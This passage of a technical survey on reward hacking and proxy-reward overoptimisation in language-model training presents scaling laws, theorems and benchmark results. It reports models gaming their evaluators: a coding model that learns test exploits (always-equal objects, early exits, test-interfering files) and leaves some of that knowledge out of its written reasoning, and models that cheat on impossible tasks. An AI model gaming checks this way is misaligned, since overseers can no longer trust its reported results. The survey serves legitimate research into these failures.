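| Human solutions against those of a GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o's right and wrong answers, each in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One right answer against one wrong answer from varied models | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three right answers against three wrong ones from varied models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

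The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a reward model prefers correct human solutions to incorrect machine-written ones. The human solutions explained little and averaged 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones went through every step and averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by favouring short answers. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human solutions with longer machine-written versions, one model's accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that it had been relying on length.

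These figures concern overoptimisation, and only indirectly the quality of the trained policy. The degree of overoptimisation explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO, but the best test for overoptimisation was not the best test for PPO results. One version of the test explained nearly 90% of the variation in overoptimisation and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results.

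Shang and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they trained four small language models with 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since the policy should give that answer little probability. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Accuracy can probably rule out a reward model that is little better than guessing, but it is a poor way to choose among several good ones.

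### What a policy learns about its evaluator

The mechanism described so far does not require the policy to represent how its evaluator works. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tests whether language models learn this anyway. The paper uses PRIME to mean a combination of three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and identifying a way to get a wrong solution accepted.

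The experiment used an incomplete set of program tests as the evaluator rather than a learned reward model, which made it possible to plant known weaknesses. A program could exploit them by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a file that interferes with the tests. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained on programming problems with the share of these tests passed as its reward. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, measured true success. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, by which time about 65% of solutions were hacks.

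Beigi and colleagues measured the three abilities in three ways:

- Two other language models read the reasoning that the model wrote while solving problems, and scored it for signs of each ability.
- At intervals during training, the researchers gave the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how a wrong one might pass. The same two models scored the replies.
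- The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished replies showing an ability from replies that did not.

When asked directly, the model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting acceptance at step 47, and for identifying exploits at step 103. It began hacking frequently only at about step 164. The internal patterns appeared in the same order, each a few steps earlier. About a third of the exploit knowledge that the model showed when asked directly was missing from its written reasoning.

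The replies also helped to predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high PRIME scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with about 5% for those with low scores. The model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacked solutions also changed. At step 40 it presented 82% of them as correct. By step 200 it presented only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

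At step 180, when about 40% of solutions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In three copies, they closed two of the exploits and left one open. After 60 more steps, 49% to 61% of solutions from these copies used the remaining exploit. The models' ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues link this quick return to the knowledge the model had kept. The 3% of solutions that were still hacks may also have contributed, because a policy-gradient method can reinforce an exploit only when the policy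 still produces it.

A good reply to the direct questions shows that the model can explain, when asked, how a solution might pass a limited evaluator, but not that it uses this knowledge when writing code. The internal patterns provide better evidence on that point. When the researchers suppressed all three patterns, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the suppression did not turn the hacks into good solutions, and ordinary failures became more common.

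## How true performance changes as optimisation increases

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because a curve of true performance needs many points, and each point needs many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the judges. Most later measurements use the same design.

### A reward model that plays the human

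Gao and colleagues used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. A policy generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

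They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling this depends only on n, and equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ with natural logarithms. The fitted formulas use its square root, $d$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

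$R$ is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero and scaled so that gold scores have a variance of one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for each method. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

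With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. The gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$.

| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
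| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. Generating 60,000 answers instead of 147 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the improvement.

With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls more gradually than with best-of-n. At twice their respective peak distances, the best-of-n formula gives zero gain, while the reinforcement learning formula gives 61% of its maximum, whatever the coefficients.

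Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results accurately. It therefore does more than fit the data it was based on, although nobody has derived it from first principles.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score can fall and then rise again as the number of answers to choose from grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

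If the proxy's errors were normally distributed with the same spread on every answer, optimisation would improve true performance by less but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual decline mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data.

### What moves the peak

With the policy and the data held fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher with a larger proxy. With $\alpha=1$, even a small drop in $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the gold score there from 1.8 to 2.2.

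More comparisons also helped once the proxies had at least about 2,000 to learn from. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

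Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL distance, but not the gold score. The policy followed the same gold curve and stopped at an earlier point on it, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The researchers also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to exploit the proxy faster, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

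KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimise. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

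The formula also applies when developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model during training. If they split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports a four-round experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled fresh answers each round. Gains levelled off after the third round for most methods, broadly as the formula suggests, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. However, the reward models became more robust from round to round, especially when they learned from all the accumulated data, so the assumption of constant coefficients looks too pessimistic.

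The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. It was trained on human comparisons and has its own errors, so a policy can reach a high gold score without producing outputs that people prefer. The proxies may share some of these errors, since all the models are GPT-3 models, and the experiment cannot detect errors that a proxy and the gold model have in common. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues note that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This growing underestimate could explain some of the apparent benefit of larger proxies.

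### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution to the objective with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Read backwards, the same equation assigns every policy an implied reward:

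$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices. In standard DPO, the policy writes no new answers during training and has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit, so one might expect no overoptimisation.

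In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best results came after only a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse.

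Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more firmly than they support any one equation.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose one person prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and C the remaining 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the policy can shift probability to a great many answers that nobody has judged.

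The smallest model showed overoptimisation almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or none. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop true performance from falling.

### More capable agents and sudden changes

Gao's experiments varied the proxy more than the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the proxy fixed and made the agent more capable. Their four simulated tasks were controlling some of the cars in road traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote the true reward and the proxy by hand, so they could compute both exactly.

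Their nine proxies have three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in only part of the system. A fraud reward could have any of these flaws, for example by penalising false alarms too lightly, counting frauds instead of money lost, or covering card payments but not transfers.

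The main test increased the size of the policy network, by factors of roughly 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
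| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

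In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Other forms of capability also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic case, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

The clearest case is a traffic-control task on a motorway with a slip road. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel, and one of them must merge. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops for ten minutes, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per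 second and take 40 seconds. Average speed while the car is stopped rises from 20 to almost 24 metres per second, but the average journey grows from 50 seconds to 68, even if we count only the ten-minute wait for the stopped car.

As the networks grew, they switched abruptly from merging to stopping, and true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues found four such shifts, which they call phase transitions. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and a rising score, with little sign of what the next size up would do. Gao's curves, by contrast, are smooth, so a developer can predict the peak from smaller experiments. The difference may come from the tasks. Stopping on the slip road is a single strategy that a network either finds or does not, while Gao's curves average over many questions whose answers can go wrong at different times.

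Checking that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated would not have prevented most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 runs of each policy. It was positive in most cases, including several in which the agent later hacked the reward, and negative only when speed replaced commute time at the merge. It was also lower for fully trained policies than for the same policies early in training, so an early check would have overestimated it.

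Some of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The insulin policy reduced the patient's risk, which is what its proxy rewarded. It counts as a failure because Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cares most about cost. With insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Another patient might well choose the more expensive treatment.

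### Measurements on current language models

The rise and fall also appears with newer models and a different kind of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that give verdicts in words instead of numbers. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. This model labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges, which then chose between new stories as a policy learned to write.

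With one judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating under the gold model climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would prefer a story from the policy at its peak to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge had learned anything from the gold labels was rated 542, slightly above this policy's final rating.

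That judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Judges that answered immediately were less accurate on fixed test pairs but produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. This is further evidence that a judge's test accuracy only weakly predicts how good the trained policy will be. The advantage may be partly an artefact, because the gold model also answers immediately and could share these judges' preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

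Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, since the effect of data had not followed a clean formula in 2022. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It bounds the possible gain in true reward by

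$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, which is Gao's $d$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the starting policy cannot raise the bound, and only more data can.

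The highest gold score rises slowly with more comparison data. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by about 40%. In the experiments, the highest gold score for each amount of data followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with $r^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxies, a line in $\log M$ fitted just as well. The pattern held even when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the results do not show whether the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step.

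### Whether greater capability makes hacking more common

Recent results differ on whether more capable models game their tests more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding models tasks that they cannot solve honestly, so any pass is evidence of cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer on the ordinary versions of the tasks, cheated on 54% of one set. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend on long programming projects. Nearly all the models it compares did well on the visible tests. The stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests of the same specification, though even the strongest did worse on these than on the visible tests.

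The results of the two benchmarks are compatible if cheating depends on how hard the task is for the model. A stronger model can solve more of the projects properly, so it has less need for shortcuts, but on an impossible task its extra ability can only help it cheat. This explanation fits *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, in which most models hacked more often as the games got harder. Training also matters, since *ImpossibleBench* found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Comparing released models cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of a developer's efforts to discourage cheating.

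Experiments that train models of different sizes on the same reward are closer to Pan's design. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiments, models hacked only above a certain size, which was also where they became able to explain how a wrong solution might pass. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, all ended up hacking in 45% to 50% of their solutions. The size threshold resembles a phase transition, but it marks where hacking begins and need not involve a sudden switch within a competent policy.

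*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less when answering questions about images. But training with a reward that depended only on the outcome still pushed a 32-billion-parameter model in the wrong direction. A reward that took the answer into account improved the average result at every size, though the largest model still hacked in 11.9% of cases with clean training data.

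A larger reward model is not necessarily harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and several did worse than chance on particular exploits. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some models with 3 billion or 8 billion. Gao and colleagues found that reward models improved steadily with size when the training data and model family were held fixed. Public reward models differ in both, and those differences can outweigh the effect of size.

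## When a proxy can be optimised safely

In experiments by Gao, Pan and their colleagues, optimising a proxy sometimes lowered the true reward. Several theorems state when this drop is impossible, or how large it can be. The strictest standard requires that the proxy never rank two policies in the wrong order. A weaker standard requires only that the trained policy do no worse than one the designers already trust.

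### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies. With $J$ for the true return and $\tilde J$ for the proxy return, two rewards are hackable on the set if it contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

and unhackable otherwise. A tie is not a reversal. Two kinds of proxy pass automatically. An equivalent proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, and a trivial one gives them all the same score, so it can't guide training.

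One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if each room is either cleaned or not, with nothing in between. To increase its proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the other two rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the total can't fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more.

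Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns one true point and no proxy points. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of half a point on both, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, every unhackable proxy on that set is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A set contains an open set if, for some policy in it, every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set.

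The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Mixing these two gives any return in between. For any other policy $\pi$, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat $\pi$ on one reward and lose to it on the other, a reversal that unhackability rules out. Each policy's two mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. Policies that randomise separately at each step need a longer proof, which relies on expected return being a weighted sum of visit counts (how often the policy takes each action in each state).

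The theorem still applies if designers consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that hardly randomise, because both sets of policies contain open sets.

The theorem treats all reversals alike, whether the difference in true value is a millionth of a point or disastrous. It also counts reversals involving a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value, though training is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues remark, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They concede that the definition may be too strict.

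### Three fraud policies

The invented batch of 100,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent, shows how omitting a term affects a ranking. Suppose the bank gains one point for each fraud it catches and loses a hundredth of a point for each false alarm.

| Policy | Frauds caught | False alarms | Proxy without false alarms | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag well | 80 | 420 | 80 | 75.8 |
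| Flag all | 100 | 99,900 | 100 | −899 |

The true reward puts flagging well first and flagging all last. Without the false-alarm term, flagging all moves from last place to first.

On a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. In this example, a proxy that deducts 100/99,900 of a point, or about 0.001, for each false alarm meets these conditions. Flagging nothing and flagging everything then tie at zero, flagging well scores 79.6, and the proxy does not reverse the true ranking of any pair. Any larger deduction up to about 0.19 reproduces the true ranking, so the bank would not need to know the cost of a false alarm precisely.

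With a charge of 0.0005, flagging everything scores 50, which wrongly ranks it above flagging nothing. This makes the proxy hackable again, but flagging well still scores highest, so a bank that picked the top-scoring policy would lose nothing by using the proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem about finite sets by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Suppose the middle policy instead flags 10% of transactions at random. It catches 10 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms, so under any reward its value is a tenth of the way from that of flagging nothing to that of flagging everything. If the charge per false alarm is below about 0.001, flagging everything ranks first and flagging nothing ranks last. A higher charge reverses the order, and at the crossover all three policies tie. Every proxy is therefore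 equivalent, hackable or trivial. The original middle policy, which flags well, is not on that line, so the corrected theorem still covers the original three policies. The main theorem about open sets does not change.

The same paper extends the main theorem to world models, which are learned predictions of what will follow each action. An agent that plans with such a model may prefer a policy that does worse in reality. The extension needs a new proof because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The new proof compares how the predicted return and the true return respond to small changes in the policy. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the returns rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists at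 any policy, the two returns rank all policies alike. The extended theorem also applies when the reward and the world model are both imperfect.

For world models, the paper also works out when only small reversals are possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's transition probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance), and a reversal counts only if both returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$. No reversal can occur as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

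$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A system that judges unrelated transactions one at a time has a horizon of one step, so it is unaffected by errors in a world model but still vulnerable to errors in its reward.

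### Low average error and a bad policy

A policy's regret is the gap between its true return and that of the best available policy. A learned reward with low average error on data like its training data can still lead to a policy with high regret.

Suppose one kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples. The reward model overrates it by 100 points and scores everything else perfectly, so its average error is only 0.01. If this answer has a true value of −90 and the best answer has a true value of 5, the model scores them 10 and 5. A policy that maximises the learned score gives the bad answer every time, with a regret of 95.

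The calculation can be made general. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the average size of the error on the data, and let $C_\pi$ be the largest ratio between how often policy $\pi$ gives an answer and how often the data contain it. The average error on the policy's own answers is then at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward and $\pi^*$ is truly best,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le (C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon$$

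because the model can underrate $\pi^*$ by at most the first term and overrate $\hat\pi$ by at most the second. In the example $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 10,000, so the second term alone allows a regret of 100.

Because $\hat\pi$ is unknown before training, a guarantee in advance requires data that cover every policy training might produce. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains this for methods that directly optimise a reward learned from a fixed dataset. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that a policy optimised for the best-fitting reward can fail where data are sparse. Learned simulators have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition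 that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

The requirement is weaker for a pessimistic method, which scores each policy at the low end of what the data allow and chooses the policy with the highest score. If no score exceeds the policy's true return, the chosen policy's true return is at least the pessimistic score of $\pi^*$. Regret is then at most the gap between the true return of $\pi^*$ and its pessimistic score, so the data need to cover only one good policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind without any penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

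The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the model can represent the true reward. A fraud model that cannot represent the cost of a false alarm violates the second assumption, and neither pessimism nor more data of the same kind would add the missing term.

A KL penalty does not remove the need for coverage either. The best penalised policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer once in a million times, nobody has rated it, and the reward model scores it 20 and everything else 0. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time. If the model's scores could not exceed 5, it would do so at most about 0.015% of the time. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) takes this example to the extreme, letting the score of an unseen answer grow without limit, and restores the guarantee by assuming that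 learned rewards are bounded.

### Rare but very large errors

How much a KL penalty protects against large errors depends on how rare they are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

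$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Normal distributions are light-tailed. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues give financial returns as a real example of heavy tails.

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To build one, we can choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. Those outputs add at least $c$ to the average, however high the threshold. The table gives the KL divergence for $c=10$ when the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

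| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the new policy behaves like the old one except on a tiny share of outputs, which have enormous proxy scores. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly improve it. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy becomes no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means losing all the benefit of training, not doing harm.

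The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, it is more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, which might still allow real improvement. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence constant, because the policy can then gain most by making its rare hacks more extreme.

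If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the proxy reward rises by 4 and the true value by 2.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a natural way to relax it fails. In their counterexample, $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 comes from a large error on a middling output about once in 800 outputs, and from true quality about once in a billion. However strict the selection, the average true value of the winners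 levels off. (They give its limit as 0. It works out at 1, which supports the same conclusion.)

To see which case applies in practice, they had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, but the best one was far too improbable to be useful. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

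If reward models are usually light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality instead. They can't be sure, because they searched only a tiny part of the possible texts and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a different method to reach a similar conclusion about tails. They study how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as optimisation of the measure increases. Depending on the tail of the gap's distribution, too much optimisation can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) describes cases in which the correlation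 goes to zero while the goal keeps improving, so a vanishing correlation is not always a bad sign.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. Limiting the range also does not fix a missing term. The reward for caught fraud is always zero or one, so its errors have no heavy tail, but flagging everything still maximises it.

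### Staying near a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

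Here $R$ and $\tilde R$ are the true and proxy rewards for an action in a state, $J$ and $\tilde J$ are their averages per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are their standard deviations under the reference policy. The occupancy measure $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ gives the share of time the reference policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The proxy and true rewards may differ by any amount for state-action pairs that never occur under the reference policy.

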